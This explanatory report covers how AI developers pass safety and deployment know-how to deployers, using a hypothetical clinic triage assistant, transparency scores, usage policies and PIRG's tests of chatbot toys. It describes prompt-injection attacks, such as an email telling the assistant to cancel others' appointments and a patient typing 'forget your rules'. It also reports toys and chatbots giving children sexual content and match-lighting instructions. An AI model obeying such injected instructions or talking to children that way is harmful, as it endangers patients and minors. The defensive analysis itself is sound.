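# How AI safety and deployment practices pass from model developers to the organisations that use their models

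## Developers, deployers and the knowledge that has to pass between them

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Most organisations that use these models did not help make them. A bank, a hospital or a toy maker rents access to a model, or buys a product that another firm has built on one, for use in its own business. The developers have learned a good deal about how their models fail and how to run them safely, both by testing them and by seeing what goes wrong. How safely other organisations use the models depends in part on how much of that knowledge reaches them, and in what form.

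A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains a model and offers it to others. A deployer uses a model, or a product built on one, in its own work or services (EU law defines the term more narrowly). Some deployers are also downstream developers, which build their own applications on someone else's model. Two overlapping kinds of know-how have to pass between these organisations. Safety practice means repeatable ways of finding, preventing or limiting harm from an AI system, and deployment practice means repeatable ways of making the system work reliably inside an organisation.

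### From the developer to the patient

In a hypothetical case, a chain of clinics buys an assistant that books appointments and asks patients about their symptoms, so that urgent cases get the early slots. A small software firm sells the assistant, which it built on a frontier model. The firm accesses the model through a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that rents out computing power and hosts other companies' models. A consultancy connects the assistant to the clinics' booking system and trains the receptionists. The end user is a patient who tells the assistant she has had a headache since Tuesday.

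Real supply chains are messier. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on public documents about dealings around 36 model providers and identifies relationships among about 9,700 organisations. It describes a network rather than a line, because firms hold several roles at once (a cloud provider may also train models and sell applications) and user data can flow back to improve upstream models. The map is densest around the large providers and omits private deals, so its coverage is probably thinnest at the end of the chain, where a clinic deals with its small supplier.

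Each party sees little beyond its own part of this network. The software firm steers the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the patient's words. Others in the chain can add their own instructions, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation can see only the ones it wrote. The clinics may therefore be responsible for an assistant whose instructions they have never read.

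How much the developer sees depends on where the customer bought access. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models through Bedrock. It copies each model a developer delivers into accounts that AWS staff run. The developer has no access to those accounts, so it cannot see customers' prompts or the model's answers, according to AWS's *Data protection*. On Foundry, Microsoft's rival service, Anthropic runs its Claude models itself and processes the data, although customers with sensitive work can choose to have nothing retained. Automatic safeguards there can flag content for review by Anthropic's safety staff, InfoQ (2026) reported. If the software firm moved the assistant from Bedrock to Foundry, Anthropic could go from seeing none of the patients' conversations to seeing a few of them without anyone at the clinics noticing.

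### Who knows what

Developers know how a model fails but not what people will use it for. Deployers know that, and how much harm a failure would do, but they are often unaware of ways of failing that others have already found. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for spreading regulatory duties along the chain from developer to deployer on this asymmetry. It adds that the firms in the middle are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers, yet they adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs. The paper is a legal analysis and does not measure how much knowledge fails to pass between developers and deployers.

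An organisation at the end of the chain may be unaware of a risk because a supplier has kept the knowledge to itself, most likely for commercial reasons. Much of what developers know about safety problems during development, and about their models' results in internal tests, remains undisclosed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A supplier may also have created a risk without noticing, or the risk may arise only when the parts are combined. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) illustrates this last case with an imagined support chatbot for employees. A worker writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a bought-in classifier labels the combined text a mental health crisis, another model writes a therapeutic reply, and his passing complaint becomes a formal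 report to his employer, an outcome that no single supplier created.

These causes call for different remedies. Disclosure helps when a supplier is keeping information secret, but it does nothing about a risk that no supplier has noticed, and little about one that exists only in the finished product. Somebody has to test that product as a whole, taking into account the clinics' booking rules and patients. The software firm could press the developer for more, but its bargaining position would be weak. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) observes that developers have know-how, evaluation resources and bargaining power that downstream firms typically cannot match.

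Knowledge also has to pass from deployers back to developers. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse*, written after the company had sold access to its models for two years, reports that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most, and that it could have learned this only from real deployment. A developer that cannot see the prompts, as on Bedrock, depends on customers to report what happened.

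For the clinics' assistant to be safe, each party needs some knowledge that it cannot get from where it stands:

| Party | Can see | Can change | Must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own test results, and customers' conversations only where the sales channel allows | Training, built-in refusals, terms of use, withdrawal of the model | That people use the model to sort symptoms by urgency, and which errors turned up when they did |
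| Cloud provider | Traffic on its servers, within the retention terms | Filters, retention options, suspension of an account | That suspending this account would cut patients off from booking |
| Software firm | Its own instructions, code and logs | System prompt, connected data and tools, choice of model | The model's known failures on medical questions, how the clinics rank urgency, and when the developer alters the model |
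| Consultancy | The clinics' systems, while the contract lasts | Permissions, links to the booking system, staff training | Which actions the assistant must never be able to take |
| Clinic chain | Patients, staff and what became of each case | Where staff check the assistant's work, and whether to use it at all | Which symptoms the assistant tends to underrate, and whom to alert when it errs |
| Patient | The answers on her screen | What she types | That she is writing to software, that it can miss an emergency, and how to reach a person |

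When control is divided this way, some responsibilities can be left with no one. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, warned of this in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which followed an April 2024 workshop, and said that sparse documentation for downstream developers can make the problem worse.

### Where safety and deployment practice agree, and where they collide

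The same measure often improves both security and reliability. Suppose an assistant that books follow-ups for clinics reads a patient's email containing a line that tells it to cancel everyone else's appointments. If it obeys, the clinics have suffered a prompt injection, an attack in which a model wrongly follows instructions in text it reads. A sensible precaution is to give the assistant only the permissions it needs, so that it can offer free slots to the patient who is writing but cannot change anyone else's appointments. This limits what an attacker can do, and it also keeps the booking system dependable when the assistant misreads a date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, similarly says that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents (systems that act as well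 as answer) are holding back their adoption, so progress on either serves businesses as much as it protects people.

The two kinds of practice conflict over data retention. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to its Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 models, to catch misuse. On Bedrock, AWS does the reviewing and keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Data retention*. But an organisation that handles medical records may well forbid its suppliers to store any data. If the software firm has set its account to zero retention, Bedrock rejects every request to the Fable models with an error. The firm can stay with Claude Opus 4.8, which permits zero retention, or let AWS keep patients' information for up to 30 days. Some customers qualify for an exemption, which ends on 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

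Both keeping and not keeping user data can carry risks. Retention helps reviewers find people who abuse a powerful model, but it also creates a store of symptoms that could leak. PYMNTS reported in *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* that Microsoft balked at Anthropic's rule when Fable 5 came out in June 2026. The rule then set retention at 30 days on every platform, and at up to two years for content that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. InfoQ quoted a Reddit user whose client, a large Dutch bank, reportedly bars Anthropic's models on Foundry because of its data arrangements. A single Reddit post is weak evidence, but the bank's worry is understandable.

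### Three things that go by the name of "best practice"

Advice on such choices is often called "best practice". In the strict sense, a best practice is a measure that has been tested and shown to reduce harm. In public health, Spencer, Schooley and colleagues (2013), writing for a group at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in *Seeking Best Practices*, found no agreed definition and proposed reserving the term for practices that have passed rigorous peer review and evaluation, generally in systematic reviews of many studies. Their three lower ranks are, in descending order, "leading" practices, supported by peer-reviewed studies; "promising" practices, supported by unpublished evaluations; and "emerging" practices, supported by a plausible rationale and early reports from the field. A practice can move down the scale as conditions change.

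People also use the phrase more loosely for a convention, meaning whatever most firms in a trade do. A convention may spread because it works, or because it is cheap and no firm wants to be the only one without it. For example, a line under every answer saying that it is not medical advice would count as a convention, whether or not it changes what patients do.

The phrase "best practice" also covers a supplier's advice about its own product. Such advice may be sound and rest on long experience, but the supplier has a product to sell, and in the clinics' case it has not seen how the advice works in a waiting room. *When 'Best' Practice Isn't…*, an article about medical education, objects that the phrase can remove the who, what, when and where from a recommendation, and proposes dropping it. The clinics need not go that far. When the software firm assures them that its assistant follows best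 practice, it is enough to ask whether the firm means a trial that found fewer missed emergencies, a habit of the trade, or a page on the developer's website. For agents at least, the answer will vary from one measure to the next, because the practices and the evidence behind them differ considerably in maturity, as the *Singapore Consensus* acknowledges.

Most early guidance on deploying these models came from their suppliers. In June 2022 OpenAI and two smaller developers, Cohere and AI21 Labs, issued joint principles, *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022), which they called preliminary and based on their own experience of selling access to models. The principles ask providers to prohibit misuse, document known weaknesses together with safety advice for particular uses, and disclose the lessons they learn. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft welcomed them. The UK government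 published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) in October 2023, days before the country hosted an international summit on the subject. The document describes nine processes, from testing models to reporting vulnerabilities, and says that some may prove infeasible or undesirable. It also identifies a "large information asymmetry" between those who develop frontier AI and those who oversee or use it, but its advice on informing downstream users is only a few lines long, and its example of what to share is breaches of the terms of service. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, released the same month, asks developers to document suitable uses, limitations and ways to reduce risk. Up to this point, the literature had treated deployers mainly as readers of what developers write. After public comments called for attention to the roles of firms that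 adapt models, host them or build applications on them, Partnership on AI (2024) extended its guidance to cover these firms.

### Written and tacit knowledge

Some of the knowledge needed for a practice is easy to write down, such as a list of settings or a test score. Other knowledge is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit. People have it because they have done the thing, and they may not realise that they have it. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories copied a new kind of laser. He recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* that those who worked only from published articles built something that looked like a laser but would not lase. The lead between a heavy capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, but the circuit diagram did not show its length. People naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. Anyone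 who had visited a working laboratory knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode. Collins also found that nobody succeeded by learning from a go-between who had not built the laser himself, which is a reason for caution about consultancies that install systems they have never run.

Something similar could happen at the clinics. The developer may warn in its documentation that the model sometimes underrates symptoms. An engineer who has read hundreds of transcripts may know that this happens when patients apologise for wasting the doctor's time, but may never have thought to mention it. Once she writes it down, the software firm can use it if somebody there knows enough to see why it matters, an ability management researchers call absorptive capacity. The laser builders' failure was obvious, but on most days a clinic would see no difference between an assistant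 that misses one urgent case in five hundred and one that misses none.

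## Written guidance and model documentation

Written guidance is the easiest way for a developer to pass on what it knows. One document can reach every customer on the day it is published, including the small software firm behind the clinics' assistant, which may never speak to anyone at OpenAI or Google. But the people who write it have never seen the clinics, so most of their guidance has to suit other customers, such as banks, equally well.

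### What the software firm receives

When the firm considers a new model, it will probably start with the system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which combines OpenAI's account with comments from Stanford University researchers, the card for OpenAI's 2025 model o3 includes much that the firm could use, such as test results on violent and harassing content, bias, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). OpenAI also explains in the card that it trained o3 to give priority to system messages, then to the downstream developer's instructions, then to the user's. If a patient types "forget your rules", o3 should still follow the software firm's instructions.

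Other parts of the card help OpenAI decide whether to release the model at all. OpenAI checked whether o3 had reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and concluded that it had not. In a simulation, a monitor for dangerous biology requests caught 98.7% of them and missed four, which implies a test of about 300 requests. The danger is grave and the result is useful to OpenAI, but it does not help a clinic judge whether the model will respond appropriately to a patient with a three-day headache.

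Documentation can also come late, or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, and that Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took the matter up. Early adopters of Gemini 2.5 had to build on it without either document.

For instructions rather than test results, the firm has to use the developer's safety guide, which sets out what to test, what to restrict and where to involve a person. Guides to prompting and building agents mainly cover how to get the product to work, such as how to word the standing instructions, when to add examples and how to connect the model to a calendar, but they also include some safety practice. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* includes prompt-writing among its safety measures, on the grounds that a good prompt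 makes undesired output less likely even when a user is trying to produce it. The level of detail varies widely between companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that Alibaba had published worked examples for connecting its Qwen models to other software through MCP, a widely used protocol, while some competitors only named the protocols they supported.

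Migration notes and change logs describe what is different about a new model or version, so that the firm knows which of its tests to run again. All 13 companies that Wan and colleagues examined published a change log. Six, including Amazon and Meta, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it harder for a customer to be sure which version it is using. In 2024 Amazon had warned users of its Titan models that a new version might perform differently on their tasks, and promised them notice and time to move. It disclosed no such protocol for its later Nova models, although Bedrock does label each model with a stage in its life cycle. If the version changed without notice, the clinics' assistant might ask one follow-up question about a headache instead of two, and the front-desk staff would not know why.

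### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic advise

OpenAI's safety guide covers much of the same material as Google's advice for users of the Gemini API, the interface through which other firms' software calls Google's models. OpenAI presents the material as a checklist, while Google presents it as a cycle. In Google's version, the downstream developer works out how the application could do harm, adjusts the design, tests it, and monitors it after launch, repeating the adjustments and tests until the results are good enough.

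| Subject | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Try typical inputs as well as deliberate attempts to break the product | Set minimum scores before testing, build test data for the particular use, and let a second model generate attacks |
| Human review | Have a person check outputs before use wherever possible, above all in high-stakes fields, with the source material to hand | Prefer tasks with more human oversight, which often carry less risk |
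| Inputs | Limit how much users can type, and use menus where possible | Offer menus, or suggested phrases that have proved safe in the application |
| Misuse | Make users log in, and send OpenAI a coded identifier for each one | Give each user an ID and limit the number of queries |
| After launch | Give users a way to report problems, and have a person monitor it | Monitor a feedback channel and run studies with a varied group of users |

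Google is more specific than OpenAI about testing. It tells downstream developers to decide what score would be acceptable before seeing any results, warns them against relying too much on ready-made tests, and suggests they consider looking at the worst results as well as the average. OpenAI is most specific about the identifier, for which it supplies sample code. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly look dangerous, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it ends the organisation's access. If the software firm uses identifiers, OpenAI can instead block only the person responsible, so the other patients can continue booking.

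On most other points, neither company gives numbers. OpenAI does not suggest how many characters a patient should be able to type, or how many answers a receptionist can check in an hour before she stops reading them properly. Google does not propose a minimum score. It could hardly set one for every application, since its examples range from a haiku generator to a tool that helps law firms draft contracts. It leaves that decision to the application's owner, who it says is responsible for knowing the application's users and the harm it might do them.

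Some of the advice does not suit the clinics well. A menu of symptoms is safer than a free-text box only for patients whose symptoms are listed. Human review of every answer would protect patients, but it would use up much of the time that the clinics bought the assistant to save. Both companies' guides also describe prompt injection as something a user types, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. But an assistant that reads email can receive the same instruction from a stranger who has never opened the application, and limiting what patients can type would not prevent this.

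The firm also has to check details against the product itself. In February 2026 Google's guidance gave the number of adjustable kinds of harm as four in one paragraph and five in another. Google's *Safety settings* states that the adjustable filters are off by default, though a reader might assume they are on. Some protections, such as those for child safety, are always on. Google Cloud's table for business customers is closer to what a buyer needs. It explains how each safety tool works, what it protects against, its risks and when to use it.

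Neither OpenAI nor Google backs its general safety advice with evidence. For example, OpenAI states that limiting the length of a user's input helps to avoid prompt injection, but doesn't say how much it helps or against which attacks. On the scale that Spencer and colleagues proposed for public health, most of this advice would rank as "emerging" practice, the lowest of the four grades. The advice may still be good, and few people would want a trial before agreeing that somebody should check high-stakes output. But a trial could show the clinics how often a busy receptionist notices a mistake.

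Anthropic publishes the same kind of guidance. Wan and colleagues gave it full marks for what it offered downstream with its Claude 4 models, which included documentation for responsible use, defences against attacks for downstream developers and further measures for enterprise customers. The marks show that the material exists and covers the required subjects, but not how specific it is or whether Anthropic has tested the advice in customers' products.

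### From a published failure rate to a decision

Suppose that the system card for the assistant's model puts the success rate of prompt injection at 0.5%. That sounds low. Suppose also that the assistant reads 500 hostile messages in a year, and that each has the same chance of success, whatever happened to the others. Any one message fails with probability 0.995, and all 500 fail with probability 0.995^500, or about 0.08. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

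1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 0.92

or about 92%. The clinics should expect two or three successes in the year (500 × 0.005 = 2.5), and by the 139th message a success is already more likely than not.

The 92% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the attempts are independent. If all 500 messages are copies of a single attack, they may well succeed or fail together, and the chance of any success could be much closer to 0.5% than to 92%. But a patient attacker can read the assistant's replies and adjust his wording, so his later attempts are more likely to succeed than his first.

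The 0.5% figure may itself be unreliable. If the developer's testers made 200 attempts and one succeeded, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%. Over 500 independent messages, the chance of at least one successful attack would then be anywhere from about 6% to nearly 100%. The software firm could run its own tests, as Google advises, but if the true rate were 0.5%, it would need about 600 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

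The firm would also have to know how the developer ran the test, including whether the testers attacked the model alone or with filters around it, whether they hid their instructions in web pages or in emails from patients, and how many times they tried. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that the large developers support, acknowledges that a safeguard's effectiveness can vary with the model and how its developer makes it available. Average scores can also be too general. OpenAI reported an average accuracy of 88.8% for o3 across 13 languages, but a clinic whose patients mostly speak one of them needs the figure for that language, preferably for questions about symptoms.

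The effect of a successful injection depends on the clinics' own tools and permissions. If the assistant can only offer free slots, an injected order to cancel appointments has no effect. Suppose instead that it can propose cancellations, that every successful injection leads to a bad one, and that a receptionist who has to approve them catches nine bad ones in ten. The rate of harmful outcomes then falls to 0.05% per message, and the chance of at least one harmful outcome in 500 messages falls from 92% to about 22%. The receptionist's catch rate affects the result as much as anything in the system card, and only the clinics can measure it.

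Whether a 22% risk is acceptable depends on how much harm one failure could do. A wrongly cancelled check-up can be put right with a phone call and an apology. If the assistant can also send attachments, one failure could put a patient's records in a stranger's inbox, and the clinics might reasonably refuse a risk of even 1% a year. The clinics have to make that judgement themselves, however much the developer publishes.

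### How much thirteen developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an attempt to measure how much developers publish about foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many uses. Wan and colleagues at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT released the third edition in December 2025. They asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model: 34 about what went into it, such as training data and computing power, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use and effects. They approached 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public sources, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

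Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100 for the 13 companies it assessed, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the 37 of 2023. The fall since 2024 only partly reflects growing secrecy. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several of the others stricter. Four companies entered the index for the first time, all with low scores, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. The share of companies approached that agreed to submit reports also dropped from 74% to 30%. However, seven of the nine companies that appeared in both 2024 and 2025 lost points, and in several cases a company had stopped disclosing something it used to disclose, such as Amazon's promise of notice before a new version.

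No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. The scores therefore cover Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models from the same companies have since surpassed.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history. Writer scored 72 and AI21 Labs 66, but Amazon scored only 39. The four averaged 68, against about 30 for the seven companies that serve both businesses and consumers, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business demands more information than a consumer because it takes on some of the risks of any model it builds on.

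That is plausible, but four companies is a small sample, and all four wrote their own reports, which went with higher scores throughout the index. Self-reporting does not seem to explain the whole gap, since the other three companies that did it (Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged only 36. Self-selection may matter more. Ten of the companies that the researchers approached do not appear in the index, and one that declined said this sort of transparency was not appropriate for a company focused on enterprise customers. The gap is also widest on training data and computing power, and information about these is less useful to a clinic than a list of the symptoms that a model tends to underrate.

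The companies averaged 75% on the material that matters most to deployers, the highest average in any of the index's 15 main areas. Five questions in this area cover measures against downstream risk: documentation for responsible use, defences against attack that the developer builds in or recommends for downstream developers, extra measures for enterprise customers, protections in the company's own products, and ways to detect machine-generated content. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, earned every point, while DeepSeek earned none. Alibaba earned two, for its defences for downstream developers and its measures for enterprises, but none for documentation on responsible use.

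Evidence that safeguards work was much scarcer. Eight companies listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published results on how well these worked, and no company released enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. OpenAI earned its point for such results by comparing versions of o3 with and without its refusals. Stanford CRFM noted that this showed the combined effect of several safeguards, but not the effect of the training to rank instructions by itself. A downstream developer relies on that training when a patient tries to overrule its prompt. None of the 100 questions covers whether the measures that developers recommend to their customers work once adopted.

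A transparency score also doesn't measure whether anybody reads the documents. It counts only public documents, so it may miss useful ones that a developer gives its customers privately, under a contract or on the form that accompanies the EU's rules. To find out whether written guidance changes what deployers do, researchers would have to study the deployers. They could check, for example, whether the software firm cut the assistant's permissions after reading about prompt injection, and whether fewer attacks succeeded afterwards. Developers often can't answer such questions themselves. IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers, both reported that they lack information from deployers about how, and how much, those deployers use the models.

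## Usage policies and checks on who gets access

A usage policy sets contractual rules on what customers may do with a developer's model. It forbids some uses outright and allows others on conditions, such as having a person check the output. A customer that ignores the policy can lose its account, so it has a commercial reason to adopt practices that would be optional if they appeared only in the developer's safety guide.

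### The clinics' assistant under Anthropic's rules

Suppose the clinics' assistant runs on Claude. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits some uses of Claude, such as designing weapons or tracking people without their consent. It allows use in 11 "high-risk areas", including medicine, credit, housing and employment, but attaches conditions. The assistant falls into two of these areas, since interpreting a person's symptoms for triage counts as medical and setting waiting-list priority counts as healthcare access. The policy also covers customers who buy Claude through a cloud provider and the end users of products built on it, so it applies to the clinics even if nobody there has dealt with Anthropic.

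Before the clinics act on the assistant's ranking of a patient, a qualified person with the authority to change the ranking has to review it. Anthropic asks for someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and with a licence where the law requires one, so a triage nurse would qualify but a receptionist probably would not. A nurse who spent two minutes on each of 200 requests a day would need nearly seven hours to review them all. The clinics also have to tell the patient that AI helped produce the decision.

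The software firm could avoid this by redesigning the product, because Anthropic's conditions do not apply when the software follows a fixed rule and the model makes no judgement about the individual. The assistant could ask a set list of questions, and the software could then use a scoring rule written by the clinics' doctors to determine who is seen first. Anthropic also waives human review for certain decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim. Early appointments are not among them, and giving one patient an early slot usually delays someone else.

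In this way, a contract can change a product that nobody at Anthropic has heard of. The contract helps much less with carrying out the review. Anthropic requires the nurse to review each ranking "meaningfully" but does not suggest a workable pace, and neither does OpenAI in its safety guide.

### Conditions at three developers

OpenAI and Google also require human involvement in high-stakes uses, though in less detail. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. They also forbid giving tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Google's narrower prohibited-use policy of December 2024 requires human supervision of automated decisions in high-risk fields when those decisions could materially damage a person's rights.

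The three companies differ more in their rules about children. Google bars customers from using its models in any service aimed at or likely to attract under-18s, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's rewritten copy of an NBC News report from March 2026. Anthropic restricts its own apps to adults but lets other organisations build products for minors if they add age-appropriate safeguards and tell users that the product runs on AI. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, lets toy makers build for younger children. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, a December 2025 Ars Technica report, lists parental consent and compliance with COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy, among OpenAI's conditions.

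| Developer | High-risk uses | Products for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A qualified person reviews the output before anyone relies on it, and the person affected learns that AI was involved | Permits them, with age-appropriate safeguards, disclosure and additional guidelines |
| OpenAI (high-risk rules of October 2025) | A human reviews high-stakes decisions, and a licensed professional takes part in licensed advice | Permits them, with parental consent and protection from unsuitable content |
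| Google (high-risk rules of December 2024) | A human supervises automated decisions that could materially damage a person's rights | Forbids them |

A ban such as Google's is the simplest rule to understand, but a toy maker can't learn from it how to make a toy safe. OpenAI's conditions give a little more guidance, but COPPA governs the collection of children's data, so a toy could fully comply with it and still explain to a four-year-old how to light a match.

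Customers also have to keep up with policy changes. In 2025 Anthropic stated that its high-risk conditions covered only output that reached consumers, not dealings between businesses. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation, such as setting a worker's shifts. A company that began using Claude for staff rotas under the old rules may now need a qualified reviewer. The rules have loosened for journalism, which is no longer on the high-risk list (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*).

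Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications. Anthropic gave customers five weeks' notice, from 8 October to 12 November. Even a clarification can change what a deployer does. Cornelißen warned product teams in the German trade press article *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) that customers and their own lawyers can now hold them to whatever the text spells out. For example, a clinic's lawyer who has never read a system card may well read a contract, and may ask the software firm who the qualified reviewer is.

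### From a written rule to enforcement

A developer can easily add a rule to a contract, but finding out whether customers follow it is harder. The developer can check customers before granting access, while they use the model, or after something has gone wrong.

Checks before access are strictest where a model could help someone do great damage. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, in which customers apply to use its models with adjusted safeguards. Developers have also restricted the release of some models with strong hacking ability. For ordinary access, a customer can often open an account online with a credit card.

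Monitoring means examining the traffic between customers and the model, usually with classifiers, which are programs that flag suspect text. Classifiers can detect a request for malware because the evidence is in the text. They are little help in checking whether customers meet the conditions on high-risk uses. The assistant's traffic would include its ranking of the patient with the headache, but not whether a nurse read the ranking before the clinic acted on it, so the developer has to rely on the customer's account of that.

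When Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the customer, slow or limit the customer's use, or suspend or end access. Companies do not always act on what they detect, even in their own products. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested chatbots from companies including Google, OpenAI and Meta in 1,050 experiments between December 2025 and January 2026. When users gave explicit signs of their age, the chatbots estimated it with 93–99% accuracy. None blocked the users it had identified as children, although the companies' privacy policies required it.

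### A teddy bear called Kumma

The best-documented test of a usage policy outside a developer's own products comes from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. In November 2025 it released *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, its 40th annual report on dangerous toys (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The report examined four toys with built-in chatbots, of a kind that manufacturers market for ages 3 to 12. Some of the makers had clearly added safeguards, but these varied in quality and sometimes broke down entirely. One toy, a $99 teddy bear, discussed sexual subjects at length and introduced ideas that the researchers had not raised.

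That toy was Kumma, made by FoloToy and powered by OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*. Kumma also explained how to light a match, adding that matches were for grown-ups, and told the researchers where to find knives. The researchers were PIRG staff, so the test showed what the bear could say to a child but not how many children had heard such answers.

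Within days OpenAI confirmed it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but it then halted sales of all its products and began a company-wide safety audit. According to the Ars Technica report, Kumma was back on sale by 12 December, and the terms of OpenAI's suspension remained undisclosed. PIRG said FoloToy had changed the toy after the audit (The National, 2025).

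The change seems to have lasted. When PIRG tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Another company, Alilo, announced a "rigorous and detailed review" after PIRG's 2025 tests, but in 2026 its plastic bunny again gave sexually explicit answers, and it told researchers where to find bleach, knives and plastic bags.

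After FoloToy lost its access to OpenAI's models and stopped all its sales, its bear, Kumma, behaved better. This is only weak evidence that enforcement works, because two toys are a very small sample and nobody outside the companies can be sure which model Kumma now runs on. Landymore reported in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy still claimed in March 2026 to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. FoloToy may have made a false claim, or it may have opened a new account under another name. Kumma's better behaviour could be due to the audit, a different model or the bad publicity.

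OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG had published its findings, so whatever monitoring OpenAI had in place did not stop the toy first. The policy gave OpenAI the right to act, but PIRG found the problem by buying a bear and talking to it.

Such testing can break a developer's rules. In written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), the non-profit Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, complained that Meta's AI terms forbid users to override safety filters, and that the chatbot company Character.AI's terms prohibit steps a tester needs to pose as a teenager. Anthropic likewise forbids customers to bypass its safeguards, including by jailbreaking, without its authorisation. Read literally, this rule could stop the clinics' software firm from attacking its own assistant to find weaknesses, a practice that OpenAI and Google recommend in their safety guides.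 Anthropic makes an exception for security testing of a customer's own systems, but the exception appears under the rules on hacking, so a cautious firm would ask first.

### PIRG applies for access

PIRG next examined how toy makers get access to models. For its March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, its researchers applied to several model developers as though building a product. They made little effort to hide that it was a toy. According to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, they signed up as "PIRG AI Toy Inc."

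According to PIRG, OpenAI, Google and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions". Landymore also lists Meta, which the copy of NBC's report does not mention. In both accounts, only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated a children's teddy bear, each in under 15 minutes. The copy of NBC's report names the three as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

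Anthropic's question therefore did not prevent PIRG from building the bear. NBC also found that organisations signing up had to agree to Anthropic's additional terms on products for minors, but people who registered as individuals never saw those terms. Someone developing a talking toy alone could miss the guidance written for such toys.

PIRG's test showed how easily a newcomer could start building, but the researchers did not sell a toy or run one for months, so the test could not show whether a developer would have caught them later. Toys on the market suggest that some products do get past developers' checks. PIRG found more than 20 toys whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models, and at least five whose sellers claimed to use Google's, despite Google's ban. Some of these claims may be false, since a few sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products and others claimed to use both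 companies' models.

OpenAI replied that minors deserve strong protections and that its rules apply to every developer that uses its API. It said that it takes action against those it finds breaking the rules, and that it runs classifiers to help stop people from using its services to harm minors. It did not explain why a company with "AI Toy" in its name could sign up without being asked about children.

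R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, told Futurism that if she ran an AI company, she would at least want a list of everyone who said they wanted to make a product for children. Asking applicants would be easy, but they could lie. Daily Voice reported that a coalition of child-safety groups surveyed Amazon in November 2026 and found many AI toys promoted for children as young as three in listings with the age range set to 16 to 18. A seller willing to do that would probably also tell OpenAI that its toy was for adults.

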